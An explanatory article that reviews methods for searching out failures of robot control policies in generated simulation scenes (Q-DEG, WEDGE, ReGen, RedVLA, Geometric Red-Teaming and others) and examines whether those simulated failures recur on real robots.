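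A search can do better than random sampling only if failures are more likely in some scenes than in others. Suppose 2% of scenes have strong light falling on a bowl from the side, and a policy fails half the time in those scenes but never in others. Its overall failure rate is 1%. Once a search has found the effect of the light, the pipeline can build such scenes on purpose, and five runs in them have a 97% chance of including at least one failure.

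### An archive of different failures

A search that only maximizes the failure rate tends to return the same failure many times. For example, if tilting the camera makes the policy fail, the search can return mostly scenes with tilted cameras. Quality-diversity search avoids this by sorting scenes into cells and looking for the worst failure in each cell. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to robot arms with a method called Q-DEG. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail.

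Q-DEG starts from ten pick-and-place tasks in LIBERO, a widely used simulation benchmark, such as picking up the bowl next to the plate. It describes each variation of a scene with 25 numbers, which set the positions of the objects and the light, the position and angle of the camera, and the colours of the background and reflections. The instruction stays the same. No language model takes part in the search, but in principle Q-DEG could vary a scene that a language model had written, as long as the code exposed such numbers. It can't replace the bowl with a mug, or change the bowl's shape as Geometric Red-Teaming does.

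Each round has five steps:

1. An optimiser called CMA-ES draws eight scenes from a bell-shaped distribution over the 25 numbers.
2. A repair program moves the objects as little as possible to make the instruction true again. If the bowl has drifted away from the plate, for instance, the program brings them back together.
3. The policy attempts each scene four times. The scene's score is the share of failures, or zero if all four attempts fail.
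4. Q-DEG reads the policy's internal activations at the start of the run, just before the network outputs an action. It compresses them to two numbers, which place the scene in one of 10,000 cells.
5. The optimiser receives a reward for each scene and shifts its distribution towards scenes that earned more.

Two scenes therefore count as the same kind of failure if the policy's first reaction to them is similar, regardless of how they look to a person. The two numbers capture only about half of the variation in the activations, so different scenes can share a cell.

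The reward is the scene's score minus a threshold t for its cell, with a further deduction if the scene needed repair. The threshold starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each score that exceeds it. If ten scenes with a score of 0.75 have fallen in one cell, t is 0.49 and an eleventh scene with that score gets a reward of only 0.26. A scene with a score of 0.5 in an empty cell gets 0.5, so the reward steers the optimiser towards less explored cells.

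Giving zero to scenes that the policy always fails excludes most impossible scenes, because a single success by the policy serves as a reference solution. But it also excludes many scenes that are possible but very hard. If a policy's true success rate in a scene is 10%, all four attempts fail 66% of the time. Q-DEG therefore finds scenes at the edge of a policy's ability but tends to miss what the policy cannot do at all, which may be what a tester most wants to know.

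A failure in four attempts can also be due to chance. A policy that succeeds 96% of the time in an ordinary scene has a 15% chance of failing at least once in four attempts, so developers need to rerun a scene before they conclude that it exposes a weakness in the policy.

Zhao and colleagues tested three vision-language-action models, allowing each search method 3,200 runs, or 800 scenes. They compared Q-DEG with random variation close to the original scenes and with CMA-ES rewarded only for failures. They counted mixed scenes, those with at least one success and one failure. Q-DEG's scenes were the most visually varied for all three models. CMA-ES generally found about as many mixed scenes as Q-DEG, but they clustered around a few arrangements. Q-DEG found the most mixed scenes on π0.5, the model that failed least often in the original scenes.

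Failures are easy to produce once a program can move the camera and lights freely, but it is much harder to find failures in scenes where the policy could have succeeded. When the researchers sampled uniformly from the whole allowed range of the 25 numbers, the policies failed almost everywhere. On average, only 179 of 800 scenes gave mixed results for π0.5, and none did for π0-FAST, an older model.

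### Weaknesses written as Python functions

Q-DEG returns a collection of scenes, and a person still has to work out what they have in common. *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose an explanation, which its system, WEDGE, then tests. The robot has to find a named object in a simulated home. SimWorld Studio can adjust the difficulty of navigation tasks to an agent's performance, but WEDGE also tries to identify which property of the home causes failures.

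The policy first attempts a set of diagnostic tasks in houses from ProcTHOR, the rule-based generator. For each run, a program records measurements such as the number of rooms, the doors along the shortest route and the distance the robot must travel before the target comes into view. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives these measurements for 15 successes and 15 failures and writes five Python functions, each computing a number that might predict failure. One of them was

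blind path ratio = distance before the target is visible / length of the shortest route

On a 12 m route where the target comes into view after 9 m, the ratio is 0.75.

Thirty runs are too few to establish a pattern, so WEDGE computes each function on all the diagnostic runs. It keeps a function only if

- it gives a value for at least 95% of runs, and the values vary,
- it doesn't closely track a function already accepted (a rank correlation below 0.85),
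- success rates in the lowest and highest thirds of its values differ by at least 10 percentage points, with a difference unlikely to be chance,
- it improves a statistical prediction of success beyond what the accepted functions achieve.

The third test requires the difference to appear, at half that size, in a random 30% of the runs as well. These precautions matter because about ten language-model calls with five functions each give 50 candidates, and two or three worthless ones would pass a standard significance test by luck. The 30% subset is only a partial safeguard because its runs already contributed to the main test, so fresh runs would be better.

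The accepted functions differed between agents. DD-PPO, a policy trained in ProcTHOR houses, had trouble when the target was visible from few places in its room, with a gap of 28.5 points between the thirds. The blind path ratio gave a gap of 37.3 points for Uni-NaVid, a navigation model trained on another set of buildings, and 37.6 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model used as a navigator. These gaps do not prove a cause. The number of rooms on the route also gave a gap of 34.8 points for Uni-NaVid, and the target usually stays hidden for longer on routes through many rooms.

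WEDGE then builds new scenes around the function with the largest gap by moving the target, changing the starting point or generating another house. It keeps scenes where the function's value falls in the range where the policy did worse than average, and drops any without a route to the target. The policy attempts each remaining scene five times, and WEDGE keeps those with two or three successes. For DD-PPO, WEDGE kept 668 of 4,215 scenes.

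Zhang and colleagues used the results to improve the agents. DD-PPO continued reinforcement learning, Uni-NaVid imitated its own successful runs, and Gemini received one successful run as an example in its prompt. The table gives success rates before and after these changes. "Hard scenes" are chosen because the agent failed in them, without explaining why it failed. The one-round column is the fairest comparison with the alternatives because both used the same amount of data.

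| Agent and test | Before | Random scenes | Hard scenes | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO, ProcTHOR | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Uni-NaVid, ProcTHOR | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Uni-NaVid, HM3D | 69.2% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini, ProcTHOR | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.3% |
| Gemini, HM3D | 57.9% | 58.0% | 60.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |

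HM3D, a collection of scanned real buildings, is the more informative test because WEDGE neither diagnosed the agents there nor built any of its scenes. Both agents tested on HM3D improved there too. Uni-NaVid's gain is better supported, with 42 more successes in 1,000 attempts. Gemini had 19 more in 300, which could still be chance. DD-PPO was not tested on HM3D, so its improvement is established only for the kind of house in which WEDGE found the weakness.

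Uni-NaVid reached 54.5% in ProcTHOR only when it was trained on both the generated scenes and existing scenes with the same weakness. Training on the generated scenes alone left it at 51.3%, about where it started, and training on the existing scenes alone gave 49.2%. WEDGE most clearly reduced search effort, needing 21,000 runs to find as many hard target positions for DD-PPO as a search without the diagnosis found in 42,000.

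### From a behaviour back to its cause

ReGen starts with something a robot does, such as a car stopping abruptly, and builds scenes that would explain it. GPT-4o proposes possible causes, including a pedestrian stepping into the road or an ambulance approaching from behind. It then rejects implausible ones, such as a pedestrian in another city. Next, it picks the road users and objects the scene needs from the simulator's list, along with details such as whether the ambulance's siren is on. If the proposed cause is a falling tree and the simulator has no tree, ReGen discards it.

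The language model next writes the scenario as a sequence of conditions: the ambulance must approach from behind, the car must brake and stop, and the ambulance must pass. A constraint solver then looks for starting positions and speeds that satisfy all of them. It found none for about a fifth of 30 driving scenarios, though some of those scenarios were possible. In one, a box falls off a truck and the car behind brakes, but the generated conditions also required the truck to leave the scene at the exact moment the car stopped.

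ReGen looks for plausible causes without feedback from the policy under test, so it is not failure search in the strict sense. Testing the policy then determines which causes are difficult. ReGen can also change one detail of a scene at a time. For example, if the car in front stops with broken brake lights, a driving system that judges speed only from brake lights will probably react too late. The same scene with working lights serves as the comparison.

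*ReGen* reports collision rates in four kinds of traffic situation on SafeBench, a driving benchmark. Its scenes caused collisions in about 87% of runs on average, compared with 83% for ChatScene, another generator based on a language model, and 52% to 71% for four other methods. Most of its lead over ChatScene came from scenes where a vehicle meets an obstacle while turning. ReGen had the lowest rate of all six methods in scenes where one vehicle passes another.

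A high collision rate is useful only if a good driver could have avoided the collisions. The researchers inspected the scenes and found no road user placed so close that a crash was inevitable. Showing that a reference driver could get through each scene would have been stronger evidence.

Reasoning backwards from a behaviour to a scene creates another difficulty when that behaviour is treated as the correct answer. In a separate test, three vision-language models from 2024 chose the intended action in only 50% to 63% of ReGen's driving scenes, compared with 77% to 90% in two existing datasets. They often chose to slow down when the scene had been built to explain a lane change, but debris on the road, for example, can make either response reasonable. A tester therefore has to check that the scene rules out other actions before counting an answer as wrong.

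### Unsafe behaviour in a successful run

A robot can complete its task and still cause harm, for example by knocking over a wine bottle while putting a bowl on a plate. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for such failures in LIBERO tasks that policies normally complete. It adds or repositions one object to create a hazard, using a prepared library of items such as knives, bottles and books. Code detects the violation, which may be a single event (such as hitting the bottle), a repeated one (such as knocking a plate several times) or a dangerous sequence (such as turning on the stove and then putting a book on it).

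Neither the placement rules nor the search uses a language model. RedVLA records the gripper's movements in the original scene and marks where the gripper travels, closes or bobs up and down. It puts the hazard in one of these places and checks, with a stand-in policy, that the violation can occur. Each time the policy under test avoids the hazard, RedVLA moves the hazard 1 cm towards the nearest point on the gripper's path or the nearest place where the gripper closed. If a move would make objects overlap, RedVLA halves the step.

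Across 135 scenarios in ten groups, the search triggered the intended violation in 64.9% of cases for OpenVLA and 95.5% for π0.5, averaged over the groups. OpenVLA's rate was above 90% in five of the six groups involving single or repeated events, but below 30% in all four groups of dangerous sequences. The average gives a group of three scenarios as much weight as a group of 35, and counting every scenario equally would raise OpenVLA's rate to about 87%.

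These percentages appear to measure whether the search succeeds at some point within ten rounds. When Zhang and colleagues ran π0.5 once in the scenes the search found for it, it behaved unsafely 59.3% of the time, compared with 57.0% in the starting scenes, before any search. Most of π0.5's percentage therefore comes from placing the hazard near the robot's usual path, and much of the rest probably comes from repeated attempts. The search raised the rate even less for π0, but more for the other four models.

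RedVLA argues that moving only the hazard leaves the original task possible. This is doubtful in some cases, because its library includes moving the target object out of the robot's reach. An impossible task can still be a fair safety test if a safe response exists and the check accepts it. For example, a robot that cannot reach a plate can stop instead of pressing on the table with more than 100 newtons of force. But one check counts any firm grasp of a knife as dangerous, so it would also penalise a robot that carefully moved the knife aside to get at the bowl underneath.

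### What keeps impossible scenes out?

| Method | What the search favours | Language model's role | Protection against impossible scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-DEG | A high failure rate in a cell with few failures so far | None | Repair of object positions; at least one success in four attempts |
| WEDGE | Scenes that show a measured weakness | Writes the functions that measure it | A route to the target; two or three successes in five attempts |
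| ReGen | A plausible cause of a given behaviour | Proposes and judges causes, writes the conditions | A solver must satisfy every condition |
| RedVLA | A hazard close to the robot's path | None | A trial with a stand-in policy; a check for overlaps after each move |

Q-DEG and WEDGE have the strongest protection against impossible scenes because the tested policy has completed each scene they keep at least once. A stronger solver could show that some of the scenes the policy always fails are possible, but none of the four methods uses one for this.

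A faulty success check can also produce a mix of passes and failures. If a bowl lands near the edge of a plate every time, a check with a tight tolerance will pass some runs and fail others, and Q-DEG would treat the scene as a useful discovery. Q-DEG and RedVLA start from an established benchmark, which limits such errors. A pipeline that also generated the checks would have to deal with false failures, which searching for failures makes more common.

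### Why a list of failures is not a failure rate

A search can produce a list of failures, which shows developers where to look. Developers can also train the policy on the scenes the search finds, and judge those scenes by how much the policy improves. A failure rate measures how often a policy fails across a stated range of scenes. The same runs may contribute to the list, the training data and the failure rate, but the list gives almost no information about the rate.

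Return to the policy that fails half the time in strong sidelight. Suppose a search spends 100 runs on sidelit bowls and 100 on other scenes. It records 50 failures in 200 runs, or 25%, although the policy's failure rate is 1%. The result can be corrected if the tester knows how often each kind of scene occurs in normal use, p(x), and how often the search chose it, q(x). The estimate is then

failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σ fᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

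where fᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Sidelit scenes make up 2% of normal use and 50% of the search, so each failure counts as 0.04, and 50 × 0.04 / 200 gives the correct 1%. But a single failure among the other scenes would count as 1.96 and nearly double the estimate. The search has spent too few runs on ordinary scenes to measure what happens there.

The correction can't be applied to the lists that these methods publish. Q-DEG changes its distribution after every batch, repairs some scenes and sets aside those that always fail. WEDGE keeps only scenes where the policy succeeds in two or three of five attempts, so the success rate in its collection is 40% to 60% however well the policy does on other scenes. WEDGE's diagnostic runs do give a success rate for ProcTHOR houses, because WEDGE chooses them without using the policy's results.

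Success rates from Q-DEG's experiments show how misleading a list can be. Each column covers one policy before any extra training, and the last three rows use only scenes where that policy had mixed results.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Found by random variation | 29.2% | 77.4% |
| Found by CMA-ES alone | 27.9% | 55.0% |
| Found by Q-DEG | 54.8% | 38.0% |

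π0.5 did better in the first three rows and worse in the last. This doesn't make π0-FAST the sturdier policy on Q-DEG's scenes, because the two policies faced different scenes, each set chosen to defeat the policy that had to attempt it.

The same caution applies to RedVLA's figures. One policy behaved unsafely in 0.5% of runs in the original scenes and 93.2% of runs in the scenes found by search. Neither number estimates the danger in a real kitchen, where a knife is sometimes in the robot's way but seldom in the worst possible place.

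Training a policy on the failures does not show how reliable it is either. Zhao and colleagues trained each policy on its own successful runs in scenes found by Q-DEG, holding out a fifth of the scenes for testing. π0.5's success rate rose from 38.0% to 81.8% on the held-out scenes, but only from 55.0% to 58.0% on scenes found by CMA-ES, and it fell from 98.4% to 95.6% on the original tasks. The largest gain was on scenes from the same search as the training scenes, so the two sets may contain near-duplicates. To find out whether the policy now fails less often in general, developers need a new random sample, which again takes hundreds of runs if the failure rate is around 1%.

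## Do failures in generated scenes predict failures on real robots?

Because of the sim-to-real gap, a policy can fail a valid simulated task but succeed at the same task on a real robot, for example if a simulated plate is too slippery. Checks that run entirely inside the simulator can't detect this kind of error, so someone has to run the policy on a physical robot and compare the results.

### Two measures of agreement

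Researchers usually test several policies in both settings and compare the success rates with two numbers. One is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where xᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, yᵢ is its simulated rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It equals 1 if the points (xᵢ, yᵢ) lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 if the two rates are unrelated.

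The other metric, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), measures errors in ranking. Each policy's maximum rank violation is the largest gap in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulation wrongly ranks above or below it. The MMRV is the average of these gaps over all policies, so 0 is best.

Suppose four policies have these success rates:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulation |
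|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 20% |
| D | 20% | 10% |

Here r is 0.99 and the MMRV is 0. If A had scored 40% in simulation and B 50%, r would fall to 0.85. A and B would each have a violation of 0.2, the gap between their real rates, so the MMRV would be (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1.

Neither number depends on which runs failed. Suppose every policy tried the same ten scenes in both settings. Policy B would then have failed four times on the real robot and six times in simulation. If the real failures were in scenes 1 to 4 and the simulated ones in scenes 5 to 10, the simulation would have missed every real failure and predicted six that didn't happen, but r would still be 0.99. Even when both runs fail in the same scene, the robot may drop the cup in one and reach for the wrong cup in the other.

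Correlation and ranking are enough for a developer who only wants to pick the best of several policies. A developer who wants to repair a policy needs to know what share of its simulated failures also happen on the robot, and what share of its real failures the simulation reproduces.

Checking whether simulated failures predict real ones requires matching runs in both settings. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), researchers copied each simulated layout onto a real table. Five policies ranked the same in both settings, with 45 runs each. One of the five was an agent that pairs a language model with another of the policies, Galaxea 0.5. In simulation, the agent solved ten layouts that Galaxea 0.5 failed and failed two that Galaxea 0.5 solved. On the robot, the counts were ten and five, and a gap that small could easily be chance. *Agentic RSR* (2026) also compares results task by task. Its system completed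 ten of 18 tasks in simulation, and eight of those ten also worked on the real robot. This result covers only tasks that succeeded in simulation, so it doesn't show how many of the simulated failures would also happen on the robot.

### How SimFoundry copies a real scene

A pipeline can make sure that a simulated scene has a real counterpart by starting from the real one. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, turn a single video of a table into a simulated copy:

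1. A vision model estimates the depth of the first frame, which gives a point cloud of the scene.
2. Gemini lists the objects. Other models cut them out of the picture one at a time and fill the gap each leaves, so that objects behind it can be separated too.
3. A further model turns each cut-out into a 3D mesh, and the pipeline fits the mesh to the point cloud to find its size and position.
4. For objects such as drawers, Gemini writes code that places the joints. A second model watches a video of the joints moving and returns corrections.
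5. Gemini estimates masses and friction, and a simulator runs until everything has settled.

This takes about five minutes per object. For the robot experiments, a person also spent a few minutes adjusting each scene. The method works only for objects on a single flat surface. The masses and friction are still guesses because they can't be determined from a video of objects at rest.

Ranawaka and colleagues call the copy a digital twin. SimFoundry can also generate digital cousins, which are variations on the twin with different objects, layouts or tasks.

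The experiments used two robot platforms. DROID has a single Franka arm with two fixed cameras and one on the wrist, and YAM has two arms with an overhead camera and one on each wrist. The comparison of simulated and real success seems to cover only DROID. Five policies attempted four easier tasks without extra training, and three of them attempted three harder tasks after training on 50 real demonstrations per task. Ranawaka and colleagues also ran the policies in scenes they built with PolaRiS, an earlier system for copying real scenes. The last column below shows the average gap between a policy's real and simulated success rates.

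| Task | Policies | r in SimFoundry | r in PolaRiS | Gap in SimFoundry (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 3 | 0.883 | 0.500 | 47 |
| Store marker in drawer | 3 | 0.915 | 0.822 | 39 |
| Throw away trash | 3 | 0.910 | Undefined | 21 |
| Serve fruits | 5 | 0.960 | 0.480 | 8 |
| Cup in bowl | 5 | 0.907 | −0.396 | 15 |
| Marker in cup | 5 | 0.995 | 0.512 | 2 |
| Clear table | 5 | 0.810 | −0.037 | 10 |

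SimFoundry's average correlation is 0.911 and its MMRV is 0.018. PolaRiS has an average correlation of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.23. Its average correlation covers six of the seven tasks, because every policy scored zero on the seventh and the correlation there is undefined.

*PolaRiS* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 between its simulated scores and those from RoboArena, a benchmark on real robots. Its method includes briefly training each policy on simulated data to adapt it to simulated images. Ranawaka and colleagues left this step out of their comparison because they wanted to test the policies unchanged. In their tests, a version of π0.5 that had received such training succeeded more often in the PolaRiS scenes. Their comparison supports SimFoundry as a test of unmodified policies, but it doesn't show how well PolaRiS works when used as intended.

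### What a high correlation can hide

SimFoundry's correlations are about the same for the harder tasks (0.90 on average) as for the easier ones (0.92), but the gap between real and simulated success is four times as large for the harder tasks (36 points compared with 9). On the dishware task, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in every real run but failed 66% and 36% of the time in simulation. The MMRV for this task is still 0, the best possible score.

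Each correlation for the harder tasks is also weak evidence on its own, because it is based on three policies. With that few policies, r would be 0.9 or more about one time in seven even if the simulated and real rates were unrelated.

A follow-up test shows where one of the gaps comes from. π0.5 completed the marker task in 20% of simulated runs, but in 76% when the drawer was already open at the start. Assuming the rest of the task is equally hard when the robot opens the drawer itself, π0.5 opened it in about 26% of full simulated runs (0.20/0.76). On the real robot it completed the task 60% of the time, so it must have opened the drawer at least that often. Ranawaka and colleagues report that, once the drawer is open, π0.5 can almost always finish the task in both settings. The policy therefore seems to get stuck at the same step in simulation as on the real robot, but more often.

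The researchers used the same range of object positions in simulation and on the robot, but did not match the exact position in each run. Their results therefore cannot show whether a particular simulated failure would happen on the robot.

### Policies trained in the copied scenes

Ranawaka and colleagues also trained policies on demonstrations generated in SimFoundry's scenes. The table compares versions of π0.5 trained on simulated demonstrations, real ones or both.

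| Training data | Store marker, simulated | Store marker, real | Throw away trash, simulated | Throw away trash, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 60% | 20% | 48% | 20% |
| Real | 20% | 60% | 4% | 48% |
| Both | 60% | 92% | 60% | 96% |

The simulation ranks the first two versions in the wrong order on both tasks. At storing the marker, the policy trained in simulation succeeds three times as often as the other in simulation, but only a third as often on the real robot. This may be partly because the researchers used simulated success to choose which saved version of each policy to test on the robot. A simulator that ranks policies trained on real data well can still mislead a developer who compares them with a policy trained in that simulator.

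On the two-armed robot, a policy trained only on the twin of the trash task succeeded in 97% of simulated runs and none of the real ones. Adding nine cousin objects to the training raised real success to 28%. Across both platforms, cousin objects improved real success in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 15 percentage points on average. Some policies trained only on simulated demonstrations of a task had high real success rates, with 99% for putting a pot on a stove and 100% for stacking unfamiliar dishware. Cousin layouts and cousin tasks also helped, but the detailed results for those come from simulation.

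In another experiment, Gemini proposed 13 tasks for a real cluttered table that SimFoundry had copied into simulation, so the researchers could also test the tasks on the real robot. The original π0.5 succeeded in 30% of simulated runs and 28% of real ones. One version trained on generated demonstrations succeeded in 51% of simulated runs and 45% of real ones, and another succeeded in 61% and 46%. On seven tasks without generated demonstrations, the real success rate barely changed: it was 26% before training, and 29% and 26% after.

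These averages suggest that model-written tasks can give useful scores when the scene is real, but the generated goals were not always consistent. For example, the instructions were to put the baseball in the bowl and to put the eraser in the bowl, but Gemini's goals were for the baseball to be "inside" the bowl and the eraser to be "on top of" it.

### Invented scenes have no original

No well-known study has tested whether failures in scenes freely invented by a language model recur on a real robot. A room generated by Holodeck or SceneSmith has no real counterpart, so someone would have to build one, finding or making objects with the right shapes, masses and friction and placing them accurately. SceneSmith evaluated policies only in simulation. GenSim included trials on a real arm, but they measured whether generated training tasks improved a policy, not whether simulated failures recurred.

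An easier approach is to start with a situation that people can reproduce and change one thing. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes the shape of a single object, which can then be 3D printed. The method starts with an object that the policy usually handles well. A person or GPT-4o picks a few points on its surface, and a search program moves those points to stretch or dent the object while other points stay fixed. The simulator runs the policy on each new shape, and the search continues from the shapes with the lowest success rates. Goel and colleagues call the resulting objects CrashShapes.

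Across 22 household objects, the search reduced simulated grasping success by an average of 76% compared with the original shapes. With a limit on how far the points could move, the reduction was still 58%. The researchers printed four CrashShapes, including two versions of a USB plug that the robot had to insert into a socket.

| Object | Real success with original shape | Real success with CrashShape | Trials per CrashShape |
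|---|---|---|---|
| USB plug, first shape | 90% | 22.5% | 40 |
| USB plug, second shape | 90% | 55% | 40 |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% | 20 |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% | 20 |

All four drops are too large to be due to chance. For the plugs, the simulated rates were 96% with the original shape and 25% and 45% with the two CrashShapes, which is close to the real rates. In the grasping tests, the researchers printed the original bottle and screwdriver in the same plastic as the altered ones, so the material cannot explain the difference.

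In the plug experiment, the policies inserted real versions of the altered plugs in 90% and 82.5% of trials after further training on them in simulation. The altered plugs therefore fit the socket, and the original failures came from the policies. The bottle and the screwdriver had no such test, and their alterations may have made them harder for any robot to hold.

Goel and colleagues do not describe a rule for choosing which four shapes to print. Even if they had picked them at random, confirming all four would be compatible with a true confirmation rate as low as 47%. They also warn that their simulator only approximates contact and friction, so shapes that cause simulated failures in other tasks may not cause failures on real robots.

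### Safety scenes in a video model

Dangerous situations are harder to recreate physically. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the physics simulator with Google's video model Veo 2, further trained on robot recordings. Veo receives the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy uses those images to choose its next movements, and the loop continues for eight seconds. This method doesn't require meshes or friction values, but it also doesn't guarantee that the generated objects obey physics.

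Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the video model ranked eight policies accurately but underestimated their success rates. The team then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle. They rebuilt these scenes with real objects and tested five policies in them. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across the four kinds of change was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. These partly invented scenes have real counterparts, but each is a small change to a real table, made with objects the team could put there.

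For the safety tests, the team generated pairs of an image and a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a pair only if the scene contained a hazard, if judging the danger required both the image and the request, and if the situation was ambiguous. For example, the request might be for "the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe to handle.

The paper describes two of the failures. The robot touched a human hand near a red block when told to grab the block quickly. It also closed a laptop, as instructed, while a pair of scissors was still on it, which could have broken the screen. The team set up both situations with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour on the real robot.

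Choromanski and colleagues do not report how many scenarios they generated, how they chose the ones to repeat or how many times they ran each. The two cases show that the video model can reveal a real danger, but they are not enough to estimate how many of its warnings are false. The model also sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere while the gripper is touching something else, so a generated run could end in a collision with an object that isn't in the real scene.

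### Does the robot fail in the same way?

Video models of this kind are called world models. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested seven of them on three aspects of failure:

- the reason, which is either a planning error such as choosing the wrong object or an execution error such as dropping the right one,
- the stage of the task at which the robot fails,
- the boundary, meaning the change in a scene that turns success into failure.

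Most comparisons are with the conventional simulators RoboTwin and LIBERO, so they measure how well one simulation reproduces another. The benchmark also includes 400 runs by a real humanoid robot on two tasks, but the boundary test uses only simulators. The researchers ran the policies in the simulators a second time to measure random variation.

On 20 RoboTwin tasks, five policies' success rates in the best world model had a correlation of 0.597 with their success rates in the simulator, but the correlation for the stages at which they failed was only 0.052. Comparing two runs of the simulator gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance explains little of the difference. The rates of planning and execution errors in the seven world models also differed from the simulator's by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with 6 points between two runs of the simulator.

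One task was to arrange blocks by size. A policy called FastWAM failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the simulator's runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, those figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would have collected demonstrations of placing blocks when the policy failed mainly at grasping.

For the boundary test, Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar RoboTwin scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. The best model for each kind of change identified the harder scene in only 69% of pairs that differed in position, 59% in orientation and 76% in size. The models underestimated the difference in 95% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle another 20° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to zero, but four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted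 no change and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

All three questions also apply to generated scenes in a physics simulator if they have real counterparts. People have to label failures in both settings to compare reasons and stages, and to compare boundaries they also have to make the same small changes to the real scene as to the generated one. SimFoundry's drawer results partly answer the question about stages.

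The first CrashShape, an altered plug, reduced success by 71 points in simulation and 67.5 on the robot, and the second reduced it by 51 and 35. The simulator therefore overestimated the drops by 3.5 and 16 points, while the world models' average errors on their boundary pairs were 46 points or more. The tasks differ and two plugs are a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a physics simulator can reproduce such boundaries well when an object's shape causes them.

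### Which failures have tests on real robots confirmed?

| Kind of failure | Test on a real robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An altered shape defeats a grasp or an insertion | Four printed objects | Confirmed for all four |
| An unfamiliar object or background lowers success | Edited scenes rebuilt with real objects | Average success rates broadly agree |
| The robot touches a person or risks damage | Two described cases, repeated with props | Both confirmed, with no trial counts |
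| The robot gets stuck at one stage of a longer task | A drawer task in a copied scene | Same stage, but too many simulated failures |
| Clutter or layout in a freely invented room causes a failure | None known | No evidence |

Researchers found most of the confirmed failures with a search or filter designed to expose them, then chose which ones to repeat physically. These studies therefore don't show what share of a pipeline's failures would happen on a real robot. To measure that share, researchers would have to rebuild a random sample of the scenes where the simulated robot failed. They would also have to rebuild some scenes where it succeeded, to find failures that the simulation missed.
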